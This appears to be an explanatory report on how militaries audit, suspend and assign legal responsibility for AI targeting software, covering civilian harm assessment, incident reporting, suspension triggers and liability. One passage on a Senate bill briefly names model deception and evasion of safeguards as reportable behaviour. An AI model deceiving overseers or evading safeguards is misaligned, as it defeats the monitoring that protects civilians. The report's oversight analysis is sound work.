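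Auditors should sample more heavily where an error would do the most damage or where the program has the least experience, then weight the results so they still represent all cases. They should also sample rejected recommendations and people the program did not flag. Ideally, auditors should judge the evidence before seeing the program's output, because automation bias affects them too.

### How does a military assess a report of civilian harm?

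A civilian harm assessment starts from the injury and works back towards the operation. The procedure differs between militaries, but usually has five steps:

1. An official records a report of harm, which may come from the military's own video, a soldier, a relative, a journalist or a human rights group.
2. Assessors search the strike records for an operation at that place and time.
3. If they find a possible match, they gather evidence such as video, satellite images, weapon fragments and interviews with witnesses.
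4. They decide whether the military caused the harm. A common standard is whether it is more likely than not.
5. They record the reasons and estimate the number of dead and injured. Commanders can then acknowledge the harm, consider payments and change procedures.

This process can find mistakes that no check inside the software would reveal, such as a family sheltering in a building that everyone believed was empty. But it depends on someone reporting the harm, and people in a village without a phone signal may not be able to. Assessors can fail to find the right strike because a witness used a local place name or gave the wrong date. Aerial video doesn't show people inside a building or under its rubble. A statistician may later count a case closed for lack of information as one in which nobody died, even though the assessors didn't establish that.

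In an ordinary assessment, assessors also examine whether the military caused the death, but not whether software contributed. To find that out, they must retrieve the recommendation that led to the strike, so the log needs a shared reference number. They also need someone on the team who can interpret the recommendation.

### Why is harm hard to attribute to software?

A program might flag a shopkeeper as a fighter because it gives too much weight to a two-month-old phone record. If the analyst doesn't check the record's date and the commander is in a hurry, a strike may kill the shopkeeper. Avoiding any one of these failures might have prevented the death. The official report may still record "human error" because a human approved the strike, which leaves the program's part out of the statistics.

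Investigators have to estimate what would have happened without the software. They can rerun the logged case on the same version with the correct data to see whether the program still flags the same person. This shows how the program would have behaved, but not whether the analyst would have picked the same target without it. The software also affects what analysts look at first. An analyst who spends the morning on the program's top 20 names may never open the file that would have cleared one of them.

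Comparing groups of units can reveal harm that investigators cannot trace in any single case. A ministry could randomly choose half of a set of similar units to receive an update a month before the rest. Suppose investigators then find that 4% of approved targets were misidentified in the updated units and 2% in the others. If the samples are large enough, the update probably caused about half of the mistakes in the updated units, even though nobody can say which ones. Commanders may object to giving some units worse tools, but updates rarely reach every unit on the same day anyway.

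### How much harm is on nobody's list?

A military's own list of harmful events is incomplete, but a second list can help show how many events are missing. Suppose internal investigators recorded 60 events in which strikes harmed civilians, a human rights group independently recorded 100, and 20 events appear on both lists.

The outside group found 20 of the 60 events on the internal list, or one in three. If it found the same share of all events, its 100 events are a third of the total:

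60 × 100 / 20 = 300

The internal investigators therefore found about 60 of 300 events, or a fifth. The two lists together contain 140 different events, so about 160 are on neither. The estimate of 300 is rough because the lists overlap little, and chance alone gives it a 95% range of around 200 to 380.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an event's chance of being on the other. In practice, both lists tend to include large strikes in cities and miss small ones in remote villages. This makes the overlap too big and the estimated total too small, so the military's own monitoring seems to catch a larger share of events than it does.

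The same thing happens if one side learns of events from the other. Suppose internal investigators found 10 of the 20 shared events only because they read the human rights group's reports. Without those events, the internal list would have 50 entries and the overlap would be 10, so the estimated total would be 50 × 100 / 10 = 500. The internal investigators would have found only a tenth of the events by themselves.

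The estimated total can also be too large if the military mostly records events in areas that the outside group can't reach, because the lists then overlap too little. Missed matches also inflate the estimate. If clerks miss five true matches because the lists spell a village's name differently, the real overlap is 25 and the estimate should be 240. The total is also distorted if either list includes events that never happened or that another force caused.

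The result is an estimate of all harmful events, whether or not software played a part. To estimate how many involved the program, investigators would need to know which events followed one of its recommendations. The outside group can't know that, so the military would have to check the logs for the events on both lists.

### What should an incident repository do?

Most incidents harm nobody. For example, an analyst might notice that the program has mixed up the records of two men with the same name, and simply delete the flag. If 12 analysts in different units do this in one month, the program has a serious fault, but no one knows unless they all report it to the same place. An incident repository collects these reports centrally, and it should include near misses because they reveal faults before someone dies.

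Reports need to include the software version, the recommendation's reference number and a plain description of the problem. Filing one should take a few minutes, and the system should automatically preserve the relevant logs. Repository staff then group similar reports, find the cause and warn every unit that uses the software. They should also tell the person who reported the problem what happened next, since people stop reporting if they never hear back.

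Analysts will hide mistakes if a report can end their careers. To avoid this problem in American civil aviation, pilots send safety reports to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. A military could likewise keep its repository of reports outside the chain of command of the units that file them. Protection for honest reports should not cover deliberate wrongdoing, or people could escape investigation by filing a report.

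Report counts are easy to misread because a unit that files 40 may be more honest than one that files two, or may use the program more. The repository should therefore record how many recommendations each unit handled, and its staff should compare the reports with audits and harm assessments. If auditors keep finding errors in a unit that files no reports, that suggests people there are not reporting them.

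### What has Congress proposed?

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027 (subcommittee text, May) would create a Pentagon programme much like this. It would cover AI systems that cause unintended operational, safety or security harm, operate outside their approved limits, or perform much worse than they should in realistic conditions. It would also cover near misses, meaning behaviour that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

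A designated official would collect the reports, look for recurring failures and issue alerts. The official would also decide whether each problem needs a local, programme-wide or department-wide response. For department-wide problems, someone would have to write a corrective plan and confirm that the fixes were in place for the system to stay in operational use. The programme would also need timely access to logs and model information, including for vendors' products.

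Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could report incidents in good faith without retaliation. Congress would receive an annual report from 2027 to 2031 with the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrective actions. The report would be unclassified, with a classified annex if needed.

This design is good for finding technical faults but weaker at finding civilian harm. The definition doesn't mention civilians. A program that works within its limits but recommends a wrong target might not count if officials blame the analyst who approved the target. The protected process is for people who work for the department or its contractors, so relatives and human rights groups would still have to use the separate procedure for civilian harm. The text requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline, and the official in charge would belong to the department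 that uses the software.

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, which is separate from the authorisation act, relies instead on vendors to report problems. Companies that supply the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report security breaches such as stolen models or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour, such as deception or evasion of safeguards. The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees.

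These deadlines are clearer than the House's, but a company may never learn that its model helped to misidentify a shopkeeper. The bill's list of incidents doesn't name civilian harm either, and the defence secretary could add civilian harm only by deciding that timely notice is necessary for national security or the department's operations. A combined programme would be stronger than either proposal, because analysts see mistakes in use and vendors see faults in the model. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that in October senators from both parties proposed another bill with new reporting requirements for large AI contractors. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) argue in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps in protection for civilians remain despite Congress's efforts.

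By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the authorisation act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Aviation Week reported that the chambers' December texts still differed, so it is unclear whether the final act will include the incident programme. In the meantime, the defence secretary could set up a similar programme by directive.

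## How can a harmful system be stopped?

Monitoring may show a military that a program is harming people, but the harm continues until somebody acts. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and notes that an intervention can fail because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A ministry might detect a rise in wrong target nominations within days, then take two months to work out who has the authority to respond. Or it might switch off the program but leave the names it produced on the target list.

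The military can identify a dangerous fault and still leave it unfixed for years. The clutch of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, has been a documented problem since 2010, according to Defense One (2024). In June 2022 a clutch failure caused a crash that killed five Marines. Three years later GAO counted 28 unresolved serious or medium safety risks on the aircraft, with a median age of about nine years. Newsday reported that the Navy's own review found the office in charge had not made fixes promptly, so risks kept accumulating. The people in danger were the military's own crews, who could complain to their commanders, an option that civilians misidentified by a targeting program do not have.

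Before a ministry adopts a program, it should decide who holds suspension authority, the formal power to restrict, pause or withdraw a system in use, and what evidence obliges that person to use it. It also needs a way to keep working without the program, or commanders will find reasons to leave it running. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024) requires staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone reviews it "at the appropriate level". However, each project still has to define those bounds and name the person who gives the order.

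### From one attack to the whole system

Stopping can mean anything from calling off a single strike to removing the software altogether. The last column suggests who might hold each power.

| Action | What stops | What continues | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel or suspend an attack | One strike | All use of the software | Anyone planning or carrying out the strike |
| Restrict a use | For example, nominations in one city | Other places and purposes | The local commander or the official with suspension authority |
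| Revert to an earlier version | The latest update | The software, with its older faults | The owner, if the independent tester agrees |
| Withdraw the system | All use | Fallback procedures | The official who approved it, or someone more senior |

International humanitarian law has an express rule only for stopping individual attacks. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, part of the rule of precautions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful, including when the target has special protection. The law already forbids such attacks, but Quéguiner's *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* explains that the people who plan an attack are often not the people who carry it out, and this rule makes clear that both must stop it.

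On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia that planners believed was military. After several attacks the planners began to doubt this, because Yugoslav forces rarely travelled in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and cancelled it when they learned that some of the vehicles were civilian. Quéguiner thinks they were right to stop, but adds that they might still be liable for not having doubts before the first attacks.

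Those planners knew enough about the Yugoslav army to find the convoy odd. An analyst who sees only a name and a score may never have the doubt that triggers the duty. Aircrews know even less about where a nomination came from. Quéguiner describes a crew that is ordered to bomb a command centre but sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must suspend the attack and ask for confirmation, and must not attack without it. A similar rule would make sense for strikes that rely on a program known to be faulty, but headquarters would have to tell crews which strikes those are.

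The duty is harder to apply to proportionality. If planners decide to destroy every bridge over a river, a pilot who sees only one bridge can't judge the advantage of the whole operation. Quéguiner warns that some could wrongly conclude from this that only those who give the orders can be criminally responsible.

### What happens after a bad audit?

For example, analysts approve about 1,600 nominations a month from the program that flags suspected fighters, and auditors check 400 of these against independent evidence. The auditors usually find about four mistakes (1%), and the terms of the program's approval set a limit of 3%. In May they find 21 mistakes (about 5%), which is over the limit.

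| | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One city | 150 | 18 | 12% |
| Everywhere else | 250 | 3 | 1.2% |
| Total | 400 | 21 | 5.3% |

Two things changed that month. The vendor updated the program, and bombing elsewhere drove thousands of families into the city.

The auditors tell the official who can suspend the program the same day, without going through the program's owner, who might want to wait for another month's data. The official then alerts the commanders and analysts who use the program, their lawyers, the vendor and every other unit that has the software, and informs the minister within a few days. Other units are easy to forget. GAO found that the services flying the Osprey had not routinely shared information about hazards and accidents (Marine Corps Times, 2025).

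New nominations in the city stop immediately. The program's earlier nominations there stay on the list after it is switched off, so strikes and arrests based on them must wait until someone has rechecked the evidence. An attacker who knows about the audit can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify a target without that recheck, even though the audit doesn't prove that any particular person on the list is a civilian. Outside the city, the program stays in use, but every name needs a second source until technicians find the cause.

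Before deciding whether to reinstall April's version, technicians test it on the 18 wrong cases from the city. It flags 16 of the same people, so reverting would have avoided only two of those mistakes, and the old version may make others. The main cause is evidently the movement of the displaced families, so the pause in the city has to continue.

The ministry then has to reopen past decisions. Analysts approved 600 nominations in the city in May, and the auditors have checked 150 of them. About 54 of the other 450 are probably wrong (450 × 0.12). Rechecking all 450 at ten hours each would take 4,500 hours, so investigators start with people the military might soon attack, then move to people it is detaining, and then to completed strikes. They also have to trace what followed from each mistake, because listing a man as a fighter can make his brother look like one too.

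The trouble may have begun before May, even though April's audit found no mistakes. The audit included only 20 cases from the city, and if 12% of nominations there were already wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no mistakes about 8% of the time (0.88²⁰ ≈ 0.078). Investigators should reopen April's cases from the city as well.

Before the ministry uses the program in the city again, it needs evidence that the vendor's correction works there. It can run the program in "shadow mode", in which analysts review its nominations as usual but nobody acts on them. A reasonable test would allow no more than three mistakes in 300 cases. If the program passed, the ministry could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 2.6%. A program with a true error rate of 1% would still fail about a third of the time, and the ministry could reduce that risk only by checking more cases, which would take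 longer.

The program also has to pass its old tests again for behaviour the update was not meant to change. British policy requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly because retraining can make a model lose abilities it had, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The official who first approved the program, not its owner, should then decide whether it returns to use.

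### Automatic triggers or a commander's judgement?

A ministry could write the 3% limit into its rules so that crossing it automatically restricts the program, or it could let commanders decide whether to restrict it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI guidance tends to favour planning ahead. The checklist in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* calls for procedures to disengage, deactivate or roll back systems that show unintended behaviour, and for a retirement plan with conditions that automatically end a system's use.

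The argument for automatic triggers is that people set them before they depend on the software. A commander halfway through a campaign has many reasons to wait for more evidence, and different commanders will reach different conclusions from the same facts. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the Air force grounded its Ospreys over the clutch fault in 2022, but the Navy and Marine Corps did not. Their missions differ, so both decisions may have been defensible. All three services later had to replace the part linked to the fault once it reached a preset number of flight hours. The military said this cut the likelihood of the failure by 99%, Breaking Defense reported. The services could split in the same way over targeting software, because the Pentagon leaves services and agencies to carry out much of its Responsible AI policy.

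Automatic triggers can also fail if the ministry designs them badly. If the rule required two bad months in a row, the program could wrongly nominate about 72 more people in the city during June (12% of 600). Waiting for a second sample is sensible when auditors check only 50 cases a month, because a program with a true error rate of 1% would exceed the 3% limit by chance in about 9% of audits. With 400 cases, this would happen in fewer than one audit in 1,000.

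A system can also stay within an overall error limit while making too many errors in one region. If only 30 of the 400 cases had come from the city, the same 12% error rate there would have added three or four mistakes, and the overall rate would have stayed near 2%. The ministry should set a separate limit for each region, and auditors should sample enough cases in each to apply it.

A trigger works only if someone is measuring what is supposed to set it off. An analyst who learns that the enemy is planting old phones on civilians should not have to wait for the monthly audit. The British policy is also weak on timing because it asks for performance monitoring only "at an appropriate rate", while CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* notes that a system that tested well can fail six months into use.

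The best arrangement is probably a trigger that restricts a system by default, with a senior official able to lift the restriction for a fixed period after giving written reasons. Commanders should remain free to stop using a system before the trigger takes effect. Many people should be able to pause a program, but very few should be able to restart it, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

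### What if stopping costs lives?

Pausing a system by mistake can also get people killed. If a ship's crew lose the software that ranks incoming missiles during an attack, they may shoot at the wrong one. On land, analysts working without their software may miss fighters preparing an ambush, and soldiers may die as a result. Some programs help protect civilians, so switching those programs off could make strikes less careful.

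This objection is strong, and the right comparison is between the faulty program and whatever would replace it. Suppose analysts in the city, working by hand, would nominate 150 people a month and get 15% wrong. Their error rate would be higher than the program's 12%, but they would wrongly nominate about 23 people instead of 72. They would also correctly identify about 127 fighters instead of 528. Suspending the program would spare civilians and leave more fighters at large. A commander can reasonably worry about that, but a list that is 12% wrong was never enough proof to attack everyone on it.

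Militaries can limit what they lose by restricting a system instead of shutting it down. After an Osprey crash off Japan killed eight airmen in November 2023, NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, grounded the aircraft on 6 December. It lifted the grounding on 8 March 2024 after changes to maintenance and procedures (NAVAIR, 2024). The Ospreys returned under restrictions, including a requirement to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. NAVAIR's commander, Carl Chebi, said the data supported flight only "in a restricted flight envelope", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

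NAVAIR restricted some aircraft before the crash was fully explained. Investigators had traced it to broken gears, but Janes reported that they had identified no root cause. In December 2024, after another material failure, NAVAIR ordered units to check the flight hours on every gearbox of this type. Aircraft whose gearboxes had fewer hours than a set threshold had to fly under additional controls, according to MilitarySpot (2024). The same approach would suit software updates, with tighter limits on a new version until it has a record in use.

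The comparison is limited because an Osprey crew may get some warning that a gearbox is failing, which is why a nearby airfield helps them, while a man whom a program has mistaken for a fighter gets no warning and has no way to escape. Restrictions on targeting software therefore have to prevent the error from leading to a strike.

The British policy distinguishes systems that "fail safe" from those that "fail operational", which keep working in a reduced form. Target nomination can usually fail safe because most strikes can wait, but missile defence has to fail operational. A missile defence crew might switch to a simpler ranking by speed and distance, finish the engagement and investigate afterwards.

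Fallback procedures work only if people practise them. The British policy says training should include situations that force users back to their earlier methods, and the American checklist includes monitoring users for loss of skill. A unit could work without the program for one day a month and record how many targets it finds and how many mistakes it makes. The commander would then have figures for how a suspension affects the unit's targeting, instead of guessing during a crisis.

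### Dependence on one system or vendor

A corps that has come to rely on Maven and a much smaller staff can't quickly return to the old method, even if it has practiced it, because practice doesn't replace the people who have left. Since Maven has also replaced older data systems, withdrawing it could remove the map and the messages along with the targeting tools. The Pentagon could act more freely if it could switch off target nomination and leave everything else running.

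A vendor's control over its model can further weaken the authority to suspend a system. If the model runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor retires the old version, the military has nothing to revert to. Technicians may also be unable to tell whether an earlier version has the same fault. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force told GAO companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics.

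Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The military would control the logs, the rules for escalating doubtful cases and the final approval. It would also have the right to stay on a chosen version or return to an earlier one. Their test is whether the mission can continue if a supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Wei and Shu argue for this design without testing it in an experiment, and they worry mainly that companies could constrain the state. But a military that passes their test would also find it easier to suspend a harmful model.

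Keeping a system replaceable costs money, because the ministry has to pay for a second model, test it and train analysts to use it, even though it may go unused for years. If the second model uses the same phone records, it might produce the same list of names. For target nomination, a smaller team of analysts who can work from other evidence may be a better fallback than another program. The ministry should settle the vendor's obligations in the original contract, including access to old versions and to the data needed for testing, because it will have much less bargaining power once its units depend on the product.

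## Who answers when harm has been done?

Suspending a program does not help the people it has already harmed. In the earlier example, the program flags a shopkeeper because of an old phone record. An officer looks at the recommendation for 20 seconds and approves the shopkeeper as a target without checking the record's date. The strike kills him and two customers. Their families could try to hold the state, the officer, the officer's commander or the people behind the program to account, and different legal rules apply to each.

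### The state

State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for its own breaches of international law. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in Development and Use of AWS* (2022) calls it the baseline framework for violations of humanitarian law. Its rules come from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, whatever a state organ such as an army does counts as an act of the state, so it doesn't matter who or what carried out an attack, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. Nobody has to identify the officer responsible or prove that anyone meant to kill a civilian. West adds that the state remains responsible even if its forces disobeyed instructions.

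A claimant still has to show that the attack broke a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake does. Some think the ban on making civilians "the object of attack" covers only deliberate attacks on them. In talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has argued that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction does not in itself violate humanitarian law. Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful harm even if a malfunction caused it.

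The shopkeeper's case is simpler to argue under the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because checking the date of a phone record takes seconds. Skipping that check looks like a breach even though the officer sincerely believed the man was a fighter. If the officer was rushing because headquarters had assigned too few analysts, the state could be in breach although no individual was much to blame. But if the officer had checked everything and the enemy had planted the evidence, the deaths might be an accident for which the state owes nothing.

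A state that breaches international law must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation. Usually only another state can bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims' families can't bring a case there themselves. The accused state may also hold all the evidence of its responsibility and disclose none of it.

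### The officer

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a wrongful act. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, or foreseeing a risk and taking it anyway. Negligence, or failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have, is generally not enough for an international war crime, but a country could make it an offence in its own law.

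In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) examines what happens when a person approves a machine's mistaken choice of target. The table applies that analysis to four versions of the officer.

| The officer's state of mind | At the ICC | Where recklessness is enough | Where negligence is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the man was a civilian | Liable | Liable | Liable |
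| Suspected the record was out of date but approved anyway | Probably not liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Trusted the program and never thought about the risk | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if a reasonable officer would have checked |
| Checked carefully and made a reasonable mistake | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The officer who never thought about the risk is probably the most common of the four. Automation bias therefore perversely makes officers harder to convict the more completely they trust the software. Under the Rome Statute, an honest mistake about the facts excuses the officer even if it is unreasonable, although judges may doubt that a very unreasonable belief was honest. Marta Bo likewise concludes, in research summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, that autonomy in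 targeting changes the conditions in which people think, which affects whether they meet the legal tests of intent.

The officer who had doubts would probably escape conviction at the ICC because its judges have read the Rome Statute narrowly. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the Katanga case, in which the court declined to extend liability to people who foresee a harmful result and accept the risk. Some scholars would treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but Coco found no ICC ruling that does so.

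The customers' deaths raise a separate question about proportionality. The ICC can convict someone of launching a disproportionate attack only if that person knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive, and the accused must have made that judgement personally. An officer who accepted the software's estimate of no civilian deaths would not have made that judgement.

If the officer instead discovered the mistake while the aircraft was on its way and deliberately let the attack continue, a court might convict the officer for failing to act. But according to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), this kind of liability seems to apply only to crimes defined by their result. Additional Protocol I defines unlawful attacks partly by the death or serious injury they cause, while the Rome Statute criminalises the act of directing the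 attack. The officer's failure to act could therefore be easier to punish under laws that follow the Protocol.

### The commander

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, sets out three elements. The superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or punish them.

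Suppose the officer's colonel had read the audit showing that 12% of the program's nominations in the city were wrong, but kept using them without a recheck. The doctrine of command responsibility probably wouldn't make the colonel liable, even though the colonel had control, knew about the danger and did nothing. The doctrine requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and the officer only made an honest mistake.

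In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (2026), Scharf and Bazzy propose closing this gap by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". Commanders would have to train, monitor and restrain it, and would be liable if they should have known it would cause unlawful harm. Coco objects that software is a tool and can't form the intent that a crime requires. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias suggest that "crime" could mean a prohibited act regardless of anyone's guilt, but this remains a minority view. ICC judges would be hard to persuade of either theory, because the Rome Statute requires them to interpret crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

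Prosecutors could instead charge the colonel directly for ordering the strikes. Where the law requires only recklessness, the audit would be strong evidence. At the ICC, they might argue that the colonel was practically certain to kill civilians. If 50 strikes rely on unchecked names and 12% of those names are wrong, the chance that at least one target is a civilian is about 99.8% (1 − 0.88⁵⁰), assuming independent errors. But the colonel would still have believed that each particular target was probably a fighter, and judges might require proof that the colonel knew the person who died was a civilian.

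Software doesn't always make a commander's knowledge harder to prove. Scharf and Bazzy cite press reports that in late 2023 Israel used an experimental audio tool to locate the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. The strike went ahead despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed more than 125 civilians. Scharf and Bazzy see this as a case of AI complicating accountability, but on the reported facts, people had warned the commanders about the danger to civilians, so a court could examine the commanders' judgement much as it would for any other strike.

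### The people behind the program

Designers and officials who deliberately help to commit a crime can be criminally liable. In one of Coco's examples, a data analyst hides a system's false positives, a software engineer overrides its safeguards and a general authorises the strike. All three could be guilty as joint perpetrators if they shared the plan. A supplier that contributes substantially to a crime could be guilty of aiding it. Under customary law, the supplier's knowledge of the crime may be enough. The ICC also requires that the supplier acted in order to facilitate the crime, so a supplier that only wanted to be paid might not be liable. A separate ICC rule covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime knowing what the group intends.

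Most failures in software projects are not deliberate. An engineer may use old training data, an official may waive a test, or the program's owner may ignore a drift alarm. Scharf and Bazzy would treat developers and procurement officers as commanders too. That stretches the doctrine of command responsibility considerably, since a procurement officer normally has no power to stop or punish the analysts who use the product.

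Military discipline may be more useful for dealing with careless officers. In the United States, for example, a service member can be punished for negligently failing to perform a duty, even if the failure did not contribute to a war crime. But someone must have made the duty clear beforehand. It is much easier to discipline an officer for ignoring an order to check the date of every phone record than for relying too much on a computer. Military discipline usually does not cover a vendor's civilian engineers, so the contract has to set their duties.

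### Is there a responsibility gap?

The "responsibility gap" argument starts from the idea that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee or control. If nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm it causes. Drinkall traces the term to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the problem to a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

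Responsibility for harm can be unclear even when a person approves every target that a decision-support system proposes. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, argues that people who rely on an algorithm may lack the guilty mind that a crime requires. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, distinguishes software that displays information from software that turns it into a ready-made target. An analyst using the second kind may never see the context needed to judge whether the target is lawful, which would make approval little more than a formality.

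One reply, from *The Start Button Problem* (2025), is that whoever starts the machine remains responsible, because someone always has to start it and nothing would have happened otherwise. This shows that a person helped cause the harm, but not that the person was at fault. The officer who approved the shopkeeper as a target helped cause his death, but whether the officer deserves punishment depends on what the officer knew and had time to check.

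Kevin Jon Heller's better reply is that soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime, so AI creates a new problem only if it makes the existing accountability gap larger. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) sets out this argument and disputes it. West, who considers existing law adequate, similarly thinks critics wrongly assume that someone could be criminally liable whenever civilians die. West would ask whether the commander understood the system, used it as intended and dealt properly with its failures.

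Heller's comparison is the right one, but software could well make the gap larger. A program can repeat one mistake across hundreds of targets. It also separates the people who know how often it errs from those who make the individual decisions, as with the colonel who knew the error rate and the officer who trusted the name on the screen.

Assigning duties early can narrow the accountability gap. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, recommends linking every stage of a system's life, from data collection to review after use, to identifiable people with the power to act. For example, one official could sign off on the error limit and another on the number of analysts. If a civilian is killed, investigators can then ask who failed to do their job, which is easier to establish than criminal intent. The penalties would usually be lighter than for a war crime, and the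 military would have to be willing to impose them on its own people.

Legislators could also lower the level of fault required for a conviction. Coco suggests considering a negligence offence with shorter sentences, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind. Some early experiments found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their decisions, though other researchers dispute this. Such an offence could punish the wrong person, however, because the officer who had 20 seconds to decide is easy to identify, while the people who set that pace may be far away and more senior.

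### What must investigators find out?

States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces and either prosecute suspects or hand them over to another state that will. They must also suppress lesser violations, for instance through discipline or new regulations. Failing to investigate serious allegations is itself a breach of international law, according to SIPRI. Investigations should be independent, effective, prompt and impartial. However, there are no universal guidelines on how to achieve this, and states rarely share details of their procedures.

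The type of investigation affects what investigators can find. A criminal investigation might end quickly once it is clear the officer made an honest mistake. An administrative investigation, which Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States all use, can also examine systemic faults and misconduct that isn't criminal, and can refer evidence to prosecutors. Some militaries have separate safety investigations into technical failures. The shopkeeper's case needs an administrative investigation with engineers on the team, and a criminal one if evidence emerges that someone knew about the danger.

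The decision log can show what the officer saw, but investigators also need records of what other people knew. These include the conditions in the legal review, any waivers, the orders that set the pace of work, the vendor's warnings about faults, and the names of everyone who received the audit, with dates. Without proof that the colonel opened the audit, a prosecutor may be unable to show that the colonel knew its findings. Khachatryan recommends tamper-resistant records. The military should also preserve the exact model and data as soon as someone reports harm, because the next update could erase them.

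With many machine-learning systems, such "black box" data may not explain why the program linked the shopkeeper to the fighters. Scharf and Bazzy expect the data to give an objective account of the AI's internal operations, which is too optimistic for these systems.

If a state doesn't investigate properly, the ICC may be able to. The court's complementarity rule, in Article 17 of the Rome Statute, requires it to leave a case to a state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. The national case must concern the same person and substantially the same conduct, so a technical review of the program wouldn't prevent the ICC from prosecuting the colonel.

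The ICC normally has jurisdiction only over crimes by member states' nationals or on member states' territory. The United States and Israel are not members, and both reject the court's claim to jurisdiction over their personnel for acts on a member's territory. The court also turns away cases that aren't grave enough, which would probably include a single mistaken strike. It can't try governments or companies.

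### Can victims get compensation?

Reparation is a legal duty that follows from a breach. Many militaries also make *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and admit no fault. In software cases, these allow a family to receive money without proving what the program did. But the military can refuse to pay, and a payment doesn't oblige it to explain the death or fix the program. The US Foreign Claims Act allows compensation for harm such as a traffic accident involving a military vehicle, but excludes harm from combat, for which Congress has separately authorised *ex gratia* payments.

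The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm from lawful as well as unlawful attacks. A victim's family would then have a claim even if the officer who approved the attack had done everything right. States would have to agree to create such a system, and those that fight most often would expect to pay most.

Families who sue in their own country usually face state immunity, which prevents one country's courts from judging another state's military acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by allowing claims over Nazi war crimes, and that the seriousness of the crimes did not remove that immunity.

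Suing in the attacking state's courts can be just as difficult. The US government has accepted liability for many wrongs by its employees, but not for claims that arise abroad or from combatant activities in wartime. Judges may also refuse to review military decisions. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed in 1998. The owners said the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism, but the court held that the decision to attack was a political question. If a family sued over a strike they blamed on a targeting program's bad data, a court could dismiss the case for the same reason.

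Contractors have their own protections. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a company can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. A vendor that sells the military a general-purpose model of its own design might struggle to meet the first condition. American courts have also dismissed some claims against contractors involved in combat operations, though judges disagree about how far this protection goes. Victims occasionally win, as in November 2024, when a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison, 16 years after the lawsuit began.

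Dutch judges have been more willing to examine an attack. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a residential compound in Afghanistan in 2007, because the state had not shown that it had enough information to treat the compound as a military target. Under that approach, a ministry could lose in court if it kept no record of why its software recommended a target and so could not justify the strike.

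## How well have militaries monitored themselves?

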